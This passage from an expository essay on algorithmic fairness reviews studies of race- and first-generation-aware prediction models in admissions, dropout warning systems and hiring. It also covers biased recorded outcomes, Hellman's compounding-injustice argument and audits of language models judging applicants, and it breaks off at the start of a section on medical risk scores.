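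At Firm A in the hiring example, an employer who knows that the ratings of first-generation graduates are 0.2 too low adds 0.2 to their predictions, which turns a difference of −0.02 into the correct +0.18. Rambachan and colleagues prove that, with enough data, correcting predictions this way is as good as finding the best prediction of the true outcome directly. The planner should ignore the data only if she believes that the recorded outcome contains no information about the true one. Even records that tend to be low when performance is high would be useful, since she could reverse them.

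This need not conflict with Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel's advice to leave out a covariate that is related to the recorded and true outcomes in opposite directions. Their advice is for people who use the model's predictions as they are, while Rambachan and colleagues' planner corrects them first.

Her correction is right only if her belief about the bias is right. Firm B's records look the same but its ratings are fair, so adding 0.2 there would wrongly favour first-generation applicants.

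A bias that varies within a group is harder to correct. Suppose managers mark down only those first-generation employees who have a regional accent, by 0.4. An employee with the accent whose true performance is 0.5 gets a rating of 0.1 and ranks below a first-generation colleague without it whose performance and rating are both 0.3. Lowering the threshold for the whole group would not correct their order. The procedure can still work if the planner records accents and knows how much they affect ratings.

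### Is a low grade average the right outcome?

Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* that their results may not apply to every decision. Often nobody has defined precisely what the decision-maker wants, and a data scientist picks whatever outcome is convenient.

The students in the college simulation attended many different colleges and took different subjects, so a grade average of 2.75 didn't mean the same thing for all of them. If Black and white students with similar school records tended to go to colleges with different marking standards, the race-aware model's predictions would partly reflect those standards. A single college that used the model to choose among its own applicants would then get a less useful ranking than in the simulation.

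Selective observation is a problem here too, because all the students in the data had already been admitted to a college. Part of the group difference that the aware model relies on may come from how admissions offices chose the students.

### Taking race out of a working admissions model

Lee, Harvey and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support*, tested what happens when a college removes race from a model that ranks its applicants. They used 59,833 applications to a selective, engineering-focused American university over four admissions cycles. They fitted the model to the first three cycles and used it to rank the 15,540 applicants in the last one, about 5 percent of whom got in.

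The model predicted each applicant's chance of admission, and Lee and colleagues treated the top fifth as the group that staff would read first. They assumed that reading order affects who gets in, because the class may be full before staff reach good candidates further down. The full model used everything applicants typed into their forms. The other versions left out race, intended subject, or all 29 features outside an applicant's control, such as race, sex, type of school and parents' education.

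The table shows the make-up of the top fifth. Under-represented minorities are Black, Latino, Native American and Pacific Islander applicants, and first-generation applicants are the first in their family to attend college.

| | Under-represented minorities | First-generation | Low-income |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 16% | 20% | 32% |
| Top fifth, full model | 53% | 27% | 31% |
| Top fifth, without race | 20% | 26% | 26% |
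| Top fifth, without any uncontrollable features | 15% | 11% | 16% |

Leaving out race made little difference to first-generation applicants' share of the admitted group, but that share fell by more than half when the model also left out parents' education and the other features applicants can't control. Leaving out the intended subject had almost no effect on the make-up of the admitted group.

Academic measures barely changed when race was left out. Among applicants in the top fifth who had submitted test scores, the average rose from the 97.0th to the 97.8th percentile, about the difference between 1480 and 1490 on the SAT. The university had actually admitted or waitlisted 47 percent of the top fifth ranked with race and 49 percent of the top fifth ranked without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

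Lee and colleagues conclude that removing race makes the top group less diverse without making it meaningfully stronger. But test results so close to the maximum leave little room for improvement. The study also has no data on how students did at college, so it can't show whether race helps to predict success there, the question the 2018 simulation tried to answer.

The model predicted the university's past admission decisions, from a period when it could consider race. Under-represented minorities made up 51 percent of the students the university admitted, close to their share of the full model's top fifth. The model's predictions therefore reflected both the university's judgement of each applicant and its preference for a diverse class, which Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem treats separately. Taking race out of the model removed much of that preference, along with any information race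 carried about merit.

Lee and colleagues also examined how much an applicant's ranking depended on chance. They refitted the full model 1,000 times, each time on a random sample of the same past applications, and counted an applicant's result as consistent if at least 97.5 percent of the models produced it. Only 9 percent of applicants were consistently in the top fifth, and 60 percent were consistently outside it. The other 31 percent were in or out depending on the sample. So more than half of any one model's top fifth were people whom another, equally reasonable model might have left out.

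Without race in the model, the share of applicants consistently in the top fifth fell from 9 to 5 percent, and Lee and colleagues' overall measure of arbitrariness rose by 39 percent. Results became less consistent for white, Asian, Hispanic and multiracial applicants, but slightly more consistent for Black applicants, because more of them were now consistently outside the top fifth. One likely reason for the overall change is that race had clearly separated many applicants, and without it more of them were close to the cut-off, where small changes in the data matter most.

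*Predicting College Freshman GPA* (Sanchez, 2025), a later report from the company behind the ACT admissions test, found that excluding race and ethnicity introduced no notable bias into predictions of college grades and may even have made them fairer. The report compared ordinary regression models with a more complex machine-learning model designed to be fair. The ordinary models, especially those using ACT scores, tended to do better on measures of fairness across groups. The company has an interest in showing that its test works well without information about race, but the finding is compatible with the theorem, which doesn't establish how much race improves a prediction. If the same test scores and school grades are about equally informative for every group, a college loses little by leaving race out.

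## Predicting which students will drop out

Many colleges also run early-warning systems, which estimate each enrolled student's risk of dropping out so that advisers can offer help in time. A prediction of poor performance leads to rejection in hiring and admissions, but a prediction that a student will drop out is supposed to lead to help, so the more harmful mistake here is failing to flag a student who needs it.

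### A first-generation indicator in a dropout model

In *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021) tested the effect of including first-generation status in a dropout model. They used records from one of the largest public universities in the United States, which admits 86 percent of applicants. The records covered 93,457 residential students who started between 2012 and 2018, and 24,198 students who started fully online degrees between 2014 and 2018. Students counted as dropouts if they did not return the following autumn. The dropout rate was 16.9 percent for residential students and 40.7 percent for online students.

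The aware model had 58 covariates. Four were sensitive attributes: sex, first-generation status, high financial need, and under-represented minority status, defined here as being neither white nor Asian. The others included school grades, test scores, subject and a detailed record of the student's first term. The blind model left out the four sensitive attributes.

Yu and colleagues fitted both versions with logistic regression and with gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees and can pick up interactions automatically. They fitted the models to earlier cohorts, as a college would have to do in practice, and tested them on the students who started in autumn 2018 (14,275 residential and 6,939 online). The models flagged about the same share of the new students as had dropped out in earlier years.

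Including the attributes made almost no difference. With or without them, the boosted trees correctly classified 83.9 percent of residential students and identified 54.1 percent of the dropouts. For online students, accuracy was 75.8 percent with the attributes and 75.6 percent without. The residential model did better for some groups than for others on all four attributes, especially in the share of dropouts it identified, and including the attributes did not significantly change these gaps.

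Accuracy is a weak test here. The error rates imply that about 15 percent of the last residential cohort dropped out, so predicting no dropouts would have been right about 85 percent of the time. The model flagged roughly 2,470 residential students, of whom 1,150 dropped out, and missed another 970 dropouts.

Smaller changes appear in how the models rank students. Yu and colleagues ranked the last cohort by predicted risk under each model and recorded how far each student moved when the attributes were included. In the table, "up" means towards higher predicted risk.

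| Groups compared | Residential: dropout rate | Residential: average move | Online: dropout rate | Online: average move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation / others | 17.9% / 13.5% | down 62 / up 27 | 43.7% / 44.1% | up 19 / down 14 |
| High financial need / others | 17.0% / 12.8% | down 7 / up 7 | 45.8% / 40.5% | down 60 / up 105 |
| Minority / others | 16.8% / 13.7% | down 23 / up 13 | 46.6% / 42.4% | down 1 / up 1 |
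| Men / women | 15.6% / 14.0% | down 15 / up 16 | 49.5% / 40.7% | down 88 / up 51 |

The gap of 89 places between first-generation residential students and the rest is 0.38 of a standard deviation of the moves, the largest effect among residential students, but only 0.6 percent of the length of the list. If the shift near the cut-off was close to the average, about twenty first-generation students out of the 2,470 or so flagged would have lost their flag. First-generation online students moved slightly the other way, with an effect size of 0.16.

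### Why the attributes added so little

Yu and colleagues had two explanations, which could both be true. The first was that the attributes predict dropout only weakly. To test this, they predicted dropout from the four attributes and all their combinations, and measured the fit with McFadden's R², which is 0 when a model does no better than giving everyone the average risk and 1 when it predicts perfectly. It was 0.006 for both residential and online students. First-generation residential students drop out about a third more often than others, but most students in both groups stay, so knowing a student's group helps little in predicting whether they will drop out.

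The second explanation was that the other covariates already encode the attributes. Yu and colleagues tried to predict each attribute from the blind model's covariates, and only sex was at all predictable, with an R² of 0.159 for online students and 0.187 for residential students. Proxies may therefore explain why sex added little, but they do not explain why first-generation status added little.

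This second test would miss another possibility. First-generation students might drop out more often only because more of them fail a course in their first term. In that case, family background would add nothing to the prediction once the model included those failures, even though a failed course is a poor guide to a student's family background. The attribute may improve predictions less for a model with a full term of recent results than for an employer who sees only a grade average.

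### Is a lower risk rank fairer?

In almost every row of the table, the group that drops out more often moved down the risk ranking when the model included the attributes. Yu and colleagues consider this a marginal gain in fairness because the scores of advantaged and disadvantaged groups move closer together. They conclude that including the attributes is preferable, and that the attributes might matter more at a university with larger gaps in dropout rates.

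But advisers use the ranking to decide whom to contact. If they start at the top and run out of time, they may never reach a student who has moved down. Moving students down looks kind if the score is a judgement on them, but it takes help away when the score sets the order of contact, and it does so for the groups that drop out most.

Anderson, Boodhwani and Baker, in *Assessing the Fairness of Graduation Predictions*, chose measures of fairness to suit models meant for university advisers. A student wrongly predicted to fail gets some unnecessary attention, which does little harm, but one wrongly predicted to graduate may get no help. They tested five types of model, all without ethnicity or sex, on records of 14,706 students at a public university in the southern United States. All five wrongly predicted graduation more often for white students than for others, by 3 to 4 percentage points.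 In admissions that error would favour white applicants, but here it means more of the white students who need help go without it. Using separate models for each group brought no appreciable gain for any of them.

The same reversal applies to American models that predict lower first-year grades for first-generation students once they include parents' education. An admissions office using these predictions would admit fewer first-generation applicants, but a tutoring centre would offer help to more first-generation students.

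Moving first-generation residential students down the list could still be right if the blind model had overstated their risk. As in the hiring example, they might be more determined to stay than other students with the same poor first term. Their places would then go to students at greater risk of leaving. Comparing each group's average predicted risk with its actual dropout rate would test this, but Yu and colleagues do not report that comparison, and the aware model was no more accurate overall. Their results give good reason to think that the choice between the two models hardly mattered at this university, but not that the aware model was fairer.

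### Wisconsin's early-warning system

All of this assumes that flagged pupils get help, which can be checked using records from a statewide system that Wisconsin had for about a decade. The state's Department of Public Instruction (DPI) launched the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) in 2012. It scored every public middle-school pupil on the chance of finishing high school on time, using more than 40 covariates, including race, sex, disability and whether the family was poor enough for free or reduced-price lunches. Wisconsin DPI's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* explains that the demographic covariates are used to compare each pupil with the most similar pupils possible. Each year, about 11 percent of pupils scored clearly below 78.5 out of 100 and were labeled high-risk.

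In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) compared the eighth-grade risk scores of about 215,000 pupils with their later outcomes. About 97 percent of pupils labeled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83 percent at moderate risk and just under 70 percent at high risk. The system sorted pupils well, although most of those it marked as high risk graduated on time.

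The scores were too pessimistic for all pupils, but more so for white pupils. Among pupils with an actual 80 percent chance of graduating, white pupils had scores of around 35 and non-white pupils around 60. A school that started with the lowest scores would reach white pupils before non-white pupils who were equally at risk. There were similar gaps between pupils with and without disabilities, and between richer and poorer pupils. Even when a model includes race, the same score can correspond to different chances of graduating for pupils of different races.

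In *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, reported that the predictions were wrong nearly three-quarters of the time, and significantly more often for Black and Hispanic pupils than for white ones. The first figure makes sense only for pupils the system expected not to graduate, since nearly all those labelled low-risk graduated. The second finding seems to contradict Perdomo and colleagues' results, but is compatible with them if it refers to the share of graduates wrongly labelled high-risk.

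In an invented example, 940 of 1,000 white pupils graduate, and the system flags 50 as likely to drop out, of whom 40 graduate. Of 1,000 non-white pupils, 800 graduate, and the system flags 300, of whom 200 graduate. The system is wrong about 80 percent of the white pupils it flags and 67 percent of the non-white pupils it flags. But it wrongly flags 25 percent of non-white graduates, compared with 4 percent of white graduates.

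Which of these disparities is worse depends on what happens to flagged pupils. If they get tutoring, non-white pupils who rank behind white pupils at the same risk lose out, but if they only get a label, the harm falls on pupils flagged by mistake.

### What the flags did for pupils

Perdomo and colleagues estimated the effect of a risk label by comparing pupils just on either side of a threshold, who were nearly identical except for the label. Pupils labelled high-risk were 4.8 percentage points more likely to graduate on time than those labelled moderate-risk. The comparison included 1,888 pupils, and the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 11.6. The estimate halved to 2.4 points when they widened the band around the threshold. For non-white pupils alone it was 1.8 points, with an even wider interval. The labels may have helped, but the data cannot rule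 out no effect, and the method does not estimate the effect on pupils far from the threshold.

One plausible reason for a small effect is that schools did not have to act when a pupil was flagged. About two-thirds of districts looked at the scores at least once a year. The department offered training and a guide, but according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* it did not tell schools how to respond to a score, and nobody systematically recorded what help flagged pupils received.

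The labels could also hurt students. Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, two Black students at a high school near Milwaukee, learned about the system only when a reporter contacted them. Newton told The Markup that the words "high risk" do not motivate students of colour to graduate. Townsend thought the state should use the predictions to improve schools in the areas marked as risky.

The system's uncertain benefit also matters legally. In *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* (García Mathewson, 2023), Kristin Woelfel, a lawyer at the civil liberties group Center for Democracy & Technology, explains that American public bodies may treat people differently by race only in a narrowly tailored way that serves a compelling interest. Preventing dropout may be such an interest, but that defence is weak if the system did not prevent any.

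### Flagging schools instead of pupils

Perdomo and colleagues propose something close to Townsend's idea. They trained one model on all the covariates and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as average test scores, spending and local income. Of the 11 percent of pupils the full model ranked as most at risk, 61 percent graduated on time, compared with 68 percent of the same-sized group picked by the school-based model. They argue that help that raised each pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points would add as many graduates in either group, because neither group's graduation rate is close to 100 percent.

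This assumes that the help adds the same number of points whatever a pupil's risk. If it instead prevents one in eight dropouts, it would add 4.9 points in the first group and 4.0 in the second, and would produce about a fifth more graduates under the full model. The school-based model also misses struggling pupils in strong schools.

The main attraction of the school-based model is that adding a pupil's own race, sex and test scores does little to improve its predictions of graduation, because Wisconsin's districts are so segregated. Five high schools out of more than 500 account for a tenth of the state's dropouts, and more than two-thirds of their pupils are Black or Hispanic. The model still uses some information about race, since it includes the share of non-white pupils in each school year. But it directs attention to the school, where the state can pay for smaller classes or better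 buildings, and it does not label individual children. Perdomo and colleagues warn that the result may not hold in places less like Wisconsin, such as New York City.

### After the system

In October 2023, six months after The Markup's investigation, Wisconsin DPI told school districts that it was pausing DEWS and a companion system that predicted readiness for college and careers. It withdrew the data from school dashboards on 12 October. In its letter to districts, the department said it wanted to explore tools that meet schools' current needs, and did not mention race. Nearly three years later, the department still described the future of both systems on its website as under evaluation. Districts can use its other dashboards, and the department advises them to rely on local data to prevent dropout.

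In the 2024-25 school year, 92 percent of Wisconsin's high-school students graduated on time, the highest rate since the current measure began in 2009-10, according to Wisconsin DPI's *New, certified student data available on DPI's WISEdash Public Portal*. This is not evidence that schools do better without the predictions, because most of these students were in eighth grade in 2020-21 and their schools could see their scores until the autumn of their third year of high school.

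## First-generation graduates at work, and who judges their performance

The evidence from universities stops at graduation, but the hiring example predicts job performance. *Making the grade?* (Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues, 2024) pooled 114 samples of workers and found an average correlation of 0.21 between academic performance and job performance, after correcting for errors in how employers measure job performance. A correlation of 0 would mean that grades don't help predict job performance, and 1 that they predict it perfectly. An earlier study, *Meta-Analyzing the Relationship Between Grades and Job-Performance* (Roth et al., 1996), also pooled results and found a correlation of 0.16 without corrections.

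The correlation varies widely around this average, from 0.04 to 0.37 in most settings. It reaches the 0.30s and 0.40s when the grades come from courses close to the job, such as practical placements. Grades are almost unrelated to who leaves a job.

Nobody appears to have tested whether grades predict job performance differently for first-generation graduates. The conditions that Van Iddekinge and colleagues found to matter concern the grades, courses and samples, not the graduates' parents. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning*, describe the standard test for differences in level and slope, but psychologists mostly run it for race and other legally protected characteristics. The closest work on family background is about university, where Rigdon, Kostal and colleagues, in *The Role of Socioeconomic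 Status in SAT–Freshman Grade Relationships*, found that controlling for parents' income and education only slightly weakened the link between SAT scores and first-year grades.

Most employers lack data on class background. Stansbury and Rodriguez (2026) checked the diversity goals and reports of 631 large American companies, and only 6 percent of the companies mentioned it.

The weak link between grades and performance changes the arithmetic of the hiring example. That example gave grades a reliability of 0.6, which means a correlation of 0.77 with potential. If grades and performance are both measured in standard deviations, then for a first-generation graduate compared with another graduate who has the same grade,

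difference in prediction = correlation × gap in average grades − gap in average performance

The gap in grades here is the whole observed gap, whatever its cause. If first-generation graduates' grades are 0.25 lower on average and the correlation between grades and performance is 0.77, an aware model raises their predictions as long as their average performance is less than 0.19 lower. With a correlation of 0.21, the limit is 0.05. So at the weak correlation employers usually find, even a small difference in average recorded performance outweighs the correction for grades. The model's effect on the group then depends mostly on what the employer records as performance.

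### Ratings and promotions at eight law firms

*Socio-economic Background and Early Career Progression in the Law* (2018), by the Bridge Group, a British charity that researches social equality, shows how much that choice can matter. The charity worked with eight global law firms, seven of which supplied data on 2,802 early-career solicitors, including some who had already left their firms. Trainees are still qualifying, and associates have qualified but are not yet partners. The charity also interviewed nearly sixty solicitors and senior partners.

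Among trainees who were the first generation of their family to attend university, 14 percent received the highest performance ratings, compared with 10 percent of other trainees. The gap by school type was wider, with 14 percent of state-educated trainees receiving the highest ratings and 8 percent of independently educated trainees. Yet first-generation solicitors made up 30 percent of trainees and only 27 percent of associates.

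If that fall came entirely from unequal progress, first-generation trainees would be about 14 percent less likely than others to become associates. For example, if 90 percent of the others became associates, 78 percent of first-generation trainees would. A model trained on top ratings would learn to favour first-generation applicants, because 14 percent of the first-generation group received those ratings, compared with 10 percent of others. A model trained on progression at the same firms would learn to mark them down, although both models would accurately reflect the records they were trained on.

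The Bridge Group cautions that its ratings data have some limitations, and the summary omits the number of trainees with ratings. If there were 1,000, of whom 300 were first-generation, the four-point gap would be less than twice its standard error, so chance could plausibly explain it. The fall from 30 to 27 percent compares trainees and associates at one time instead of following the same people. If the firms had recently begun to recruit more first-generation trainees, the first-generation share would be lower among associates even if everyone progressed equally. Figures on leavers offer some separate support. State-school solicitors made up 57 percent of the associates who left and 53 percent of those who stayed, compared with 55 and 53 percent among trainees.

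The hiring example needs a comparison of trainees with the same university grades, which the summary doesn't include. This omission may matter less than it seems. If ratings follow a bell curve, the gap between 14 percent and 10 percent corresponds to a difference in average performance of about 0.2 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.21 between grades and performance, first-generation trainees would need grades almost a full standard deviation better than other trainees' to account for that difference.

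A higher bar at entry is a more likely explanation. Interviewers may have asked first-generation applicants for more polish or more evidence of commitment. The firms' intake fits this account, since independent schools had educated 46 percent of the early-career solicitors but only 18 percent of British pupils in the last years of school. These figures don't prove that the bar was higher, because pupils in general are not the people who apply to these firms. If it was, a firm that replaced the interview with a model trained on the ratings would favour first-generation applicants too much.

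The interviews suggest why good ratings might not lead to promotion. Solicitors said the people who get ahead are confident, sociable and good at promoting themselves, and that partners under time pressure tend to choose people they already know. Some solicitors from less privileged families toned down their accents or feigned interest in colleagues' conversation, and found it exhausting. The Bridge Group concludes that the traits firms consider essential often have little to do with performance. It also found that nobody could say how much reviews affect progression.

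Promotion records reflect both these judgements and solicitors' own choices. Among trainees who left, 88 percent of those from state schools and 71 percent of those from independent schools did so because their fixed contract ended. A contract can end because the firm makes no offer or the trainee doesn't want one, and the records do not separate the two.

### Promotion compared with countable output

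In academia, unlike in law firms, researchers can check performance without asking a manager, by counting publications. Stansbury and Rodriguez used a representative American survey of people with doctorates in science and social science, linked to records of their research. First-generation academics, whose parents had no bachelor's degree, were 6.6 percentage points less likely to receive tenure, a permanent post, than colleagues at the same institution who had a parent with a graduate degree other than a PhD.

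Stansbury and Rodriguez then found that differences in publications, citations, journal standing and research awards explained less than a fifth of the gap in tenure rates. Academics' stated preferences about location, pay and mission did not explain it either. So a model trained on past tenure decisions would rate first-generation candidates much lower than their research records justify.

Even measures of output that can be counted can reflect some disadvantage. First-generation academics had fewer co-authors than their other characteristics would predict, and their papers were cited less than those of comparable colleagues. A model trained on citations would reproduce whatever part of the citation gap comes from knowing fewer people in the field. Stansbury and Rodriguez also found class gaps outside academia, in pay and in the chance of becoming a manager among people with doctorates who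 worked in industry.

### Evaluators who learn that an applicant is first-generation

Disadvantage can enter the records before anyone starts work. In *The Consequences of Revealing First-Generational Status*, Belmi, Raz and colleagues (2024) sent applications from a fictitious graduate to 1,783 entry-level job postings. Applications that mentioned being the first in the family to earn a degree received 26 percent fewer callbacks than those that did not, according to the Stanford business school article *Do First-Gen College Grads Face Bias in the Job Market?* (Simmons, 2023). If 10 percent of the other applications had led to a callback, 7.4 percent of the first-generation ones would have.

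The applicant was the same fictitious person in every application, so ability cannot explain the gap. Employers may have been reacting partly to the disclosure itself, which some could have read as a plea for special treatment. The experiment compares mentioning first-generation status with not mentioning it, so it doesn't show how employers treat first-generation applicants whom they identify in some other way.

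In a survey of 285 hiring managers, 62% agreed that social origin still strongly determines people's behaviour after they have left their original surroundings. On average, the managers also agreed that students from poorer backgrounds are less well equipped to succeed in business. These managers resemble the employer in Phelps's model, except that nobody has shown their beliefs to be accurate.

Belmi and colleagues then tried to shift the belief. They gave the first-generation graduate's application to 1,250 employed people with degrees, who were not hiring managers, and asked them to imagine recruiting for an important project. Of those prompted to think about the applicant's likely shortcomings, 26 percent said they would consider the applicant, compared with 47 percent of those prompted to think about strengths, such as resourcefulness. Simmons gives no figure for people who received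 neither prompt, so the discouraging prompt may explain as much of the difference as the encouraging one.

A screening model trained on recruiters' past callbacks would learn such reactions as a negative weight on first-generation status. The admissions model that Lee and colleagues studied had learned a university's preference for a diverse class in the same way, with the opposite effect. An employer that wants the attribute for its model can at least keep it from recruiters by asking about parents' education on a separate form.

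### Pay as the measure of success

Pay data are easier to obtain than performance ratings, and they look more objective. In *Who Rides Out the Storm?*, Scott-Clayton, Minaya and colleagues (2025) linked the records of a large public college system in an American city to state earnings data. They studied about 80,000 people who finished bachelor's degrees between 2010 and 2017. They measured background by family income, using receipt of the Pell Grant, a federal grant for students from low-income families. They compared graduates who had received the grant in every autumn and spring term with graduates who had never received it.

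Five years after graduation, the low-income group earned about $8,800 (12 percent) less a year. Part of that gap reflects differences in grades, college, subject and other characteristics already set by graduation. Among otherwise similar graduates, the gap was still about $4,900.

The first job accounted for much of the remaining gap, which fell to about $1,700 when Scott-Clayton and colleagues controlled for details such as industry, firm size and starting salary. Low-income graduates were less likely to have a first job lined up before they graduated, and the firms they joined paid 18 percent less on average. Scott-Clayton and colleagues suggest that graduates who need money may end their job search early, and that family contacts help others find good openings. They don't claim to have shown causation, and starting salary may also reflect abilities that grades miss. The data exclude anyone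 who moved to another state.

So some obstacles evidently continue into low-income graduates' first jobs. A model trained on salaries would predict less success for an applicant from a poor family than for a richer applicant with the same grades, even if both would do the job equally well.

The table sets the recorded outcomes side by side.

| Recorded outcome | Comparison | Difference | A model trained on it would |
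|---|---|---|---|
| Highest rating, trainee solicitors (Bridge Group) | First-generation / others | 14% / 10% | Favour the group |
| Progress from trainee to associate (Bridge Group) | First-generation share of each | 30%, then 27% | Mark the group down |
| Tenure (Stansbury and Rodriguez) | First-generation / parent with a graduate degree, same institution | 6.6 points lower | Mark the group down |
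| Callback (Belmi and colleagues) | Status mentioned / not mentioned | 26% fewer | Mark the group down |
| Earnings after five years (Scott-Clayton and colleagues) | Low-income / higher-income, similar at graduation | $4,900 lower | Mark the group down |

First-generation graduates do better only on managers' ratings, the outcome closest to a judgement of the work itself. The other outcomes also depend on who offers opportunities to whom, much as spending on a patient depends on access to care as well as on illness. Ratings can also be biased, and if the law firms' managers marked first-generation trainees down unfairly, the trainees' true lead is larger than four points.

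Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel's rule gives a firm a reason to leave first-generation status out of its model if the firm has to predict promotions but trusts its ratings more.

Requiring equal selection rates is a less reliable remedy than it looks. Zhang and colleagues studied models that use group membership during training, to meet a limit on unequal selection, but not when scoring applicants. Such a model performs better if it infers each applicant's group from other covariates. It then tends to penalise members of the disadvantaged group whose covariates resemble those of applicants outside it, and these may be the best qualified. In hiring, that could be a first-generation graduate who won a scholarship to an independent school.

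### The duty not to compound injustice

De-Arteaga and colleagues fear that an aware model will compound earlier disparities. Deborah Hellman, a legal philosopher at the University of Virginia, defines compounding more exactly in a 2018 essay on indirect discrimination. She argues that people have a duty to avoid compounding injustice, which means taking one of an injustice's effects as a reason for treating the victim worse. One of her examples is an insurer that refuses life insurance to victims of domestic violence because they are more likely to die early. Even if the insurer predicts accurately and bears the victims no ill will, its policy harms them again because of the violence. On her account this is a reason against the policy, but other reasons can outweigh it.

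The blind employer in the hiring example rejects a first-generation applicant because of a grade. If unjust conditions lowered that grade, the employer compounds the injustice, even without knowing the applicant's background. An aware model that corrects the grade penalty avoids compounding the injustice. But an aware model that marks down each first-generation graduate because the group's average performance is lower also compounds an injustice if unjust conditions caused the lower average. The accuracy of the prediction does not excuse this, just as it did not excuse the insurer.

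Hellman's account also distinguishes between statistically similar cases. A model that knew English students' backgrounds would lower its predictions for those from independent schools and for those from deprived areas. The first adjustment removes the benefit of an expensive education, while the second may punish people for having been poor.

Hellman's account is harder to apply to first-generation status. Attending a badly funded school might be an injustice, and so might having to work through the night to pay for a course, but having parents without degrees is not one, and it is only rough evidence of the other two. A prosperous builder's daughter may be a first-generation graduate who faced neither. The account also doesn't specify how strong the duty is. When an employer hires someone it expects to perform slightly worse, both the employer and the applicant who misses out lose something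 because of a wrong that others committed.

That objection is weaker for the law firms. If partners gave the best work to people who reminded them of themselves, the firms helped cause the slow progress that their records show. A model trained on those records would extend the firms' own unfairness, and one can object to that without a theory about injustices committed elsewhere.

### Reading grades in the light of the school

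Some British employers already adjust for background without fitting a model to job performance. This practice, contextual recruitment, is the employers' version of contextual admissions, and large law firms were early users. In 2015 Rare, a London recruitment company, launched a system that compares applicants' exam results with the average at their school. It also flags circumstances such as eligibility for free school meals, time in care, or being in the first generation of their family to go to university. Recruiters see this information next to the grades.

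HEFCE's findings about students who stood out from their classmates support comparing applicants with their school. The Bridge Group's ratings also support it, because state-school trainees led by six points. That lead could again come from a higher bar at entry, and it does not show how much credit a recruiter should give for a particular school.

If school exams predict job performance about as weakly as university grades do, correcting them should change a prediction only slightly. The correction matters most where a firm has a strict minimum, such as AAB at A-level, and rejects everyone below it without reading their applications. Flagging an applicant with BBB from a school where most pupils get Cs and Ds gives the recruiter a reason to read the rest of the application.

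The experiments by Belmi and colleagues suggest that the wording of a flag could matter too. "Outperformed her school" describes a strength, while "received free school meals" can lead a recruiter to think about what the applicant lacked. A firm could test this by giving recruiters the same files with the flag worded differently.

### Language models as judges of applicants

Employers can also ask a general-purpose language model to read applications. Unlike the aware models in the hiring example, it has not been fitted to records of which applicants did well. Any weight it gives to background comes from its training text and from how its developer shaped its answers.

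In *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) audited how language models make college admissions decisions. They invented 30,000 American applicants, with grades, test scores and family circumstances related roughly as they are in real data. They asked four small open models, from the Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and Llama families, to admit or reject these applicants at 60 colleges. The models favoured applicants who were first-generation or poor enough to have the application fee waived, even when academic records were similar.

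When the prompt omitted the college's exact acceptance rate, the fee waiver multiplied the odds of admission by 1.86 to 5.87, depending on the model. A 20 percent chance of admission would rise to 32 percent at the lower figure and 59 percent at the higher. Moving up by a fifth of the applicant pool in academic performance multiplied the odds by 2.45 to 3.83, so in some models the waiver had a larger effect than that. Indirect signs of family income had much less effect. Moving from one fifth of postcodes to the next richest fifth raised the odds by only 3 to 8 percent.

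Nghiem and colleagues asked the models for short explanations of their decisions. Two thirds of the explanations they analysed mentioned first-generation status, while about a tenth mentioned the type of school. The models usually counted the status in an applicant's favour and its absence against them, so strong applicants without any sign of hardship could lose out. Asking for an explanation generally weakened the effect of first-generation status on the odds of acceptance, though it also led some models to reverse rejections of poorer applicants more often. The explanations may not reveal what produced the decisions.

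This resembles the correction for a grade penalty, but its size can't be checked because the invented applicants have no later results. Marini and colleagues' data suggest that at real American colleges a prediction of first-year grades should move slightly in the opposite direction. A college might still want to favour these applicants, but the model's developer would then be deciding by how much.

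Other audits found different preferences. In *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026), six models tended to steer low-income and working-class students towards less ambitious plans after school, but treated first-generation students slightly better than average. In *Need or Reputation?* (2026), models decided who should receive scarce academic resources, such as unpublished data. GPT, Gemini and Claude favoured people from poorer countries. Gemma and Llama favoured people from the Global North, although both model families had favoured poorer students in the admissions audit.

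Audits of hiring have mostly varied applicants' names. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) also varied pronouns, affiliations and descriptive wording on 2,484 résumés to signal two sexes and six ethnic groups. Five models estimated salaries 1 to 3 percent higher on average for the male versions. Neither this study nor the nine earlier ones in its comparison table varied parents' education, so little is known about how language models treat first-generation job applicants.

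Two findings suggest that hiring models may affect first-generation graduates indirectly. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research on hiring in which models still favoured prestigious universities after their developers had reduced bias by race and sex. That would hurt first-generation graduates wherever they are less likely to have attended such universities. According to *Beyond the Name* (2026), language models also infer applicants' social and cultural background from other details in a résumé after the name is removed. Deleting a line about being first-generation may therefore not stop a model from inferring it, particularly if the résumé still lists a scholarship for such students.

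Telling the model to be fair does not guarantee fair results either. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions against bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic details about the job. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

An employer can check a language model's score as it would check a grade, by fitting later performance on the score and first-generation status together. At firms like those in the Bridge Group's study, the model's scores for first-generation applicants could turn out to be too low if performance is measured by ratings, and too high if it is measured by promotions.

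## Race in medical risk scores: cancer screening, kidney function and cost

Medical researchers can test whether the same record means different things for different groups, because they can follow thousands of patients and see who falls ill. Some of the formulas American doctors use to estimate a patient's health or risk of disease include race. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020) argued that such adjustments may direct more attention and resources to white patients than to minority patients. Medicine has since moved away from them, but race terms have worked differently in different formulas.

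### A family history that predicts for one group only

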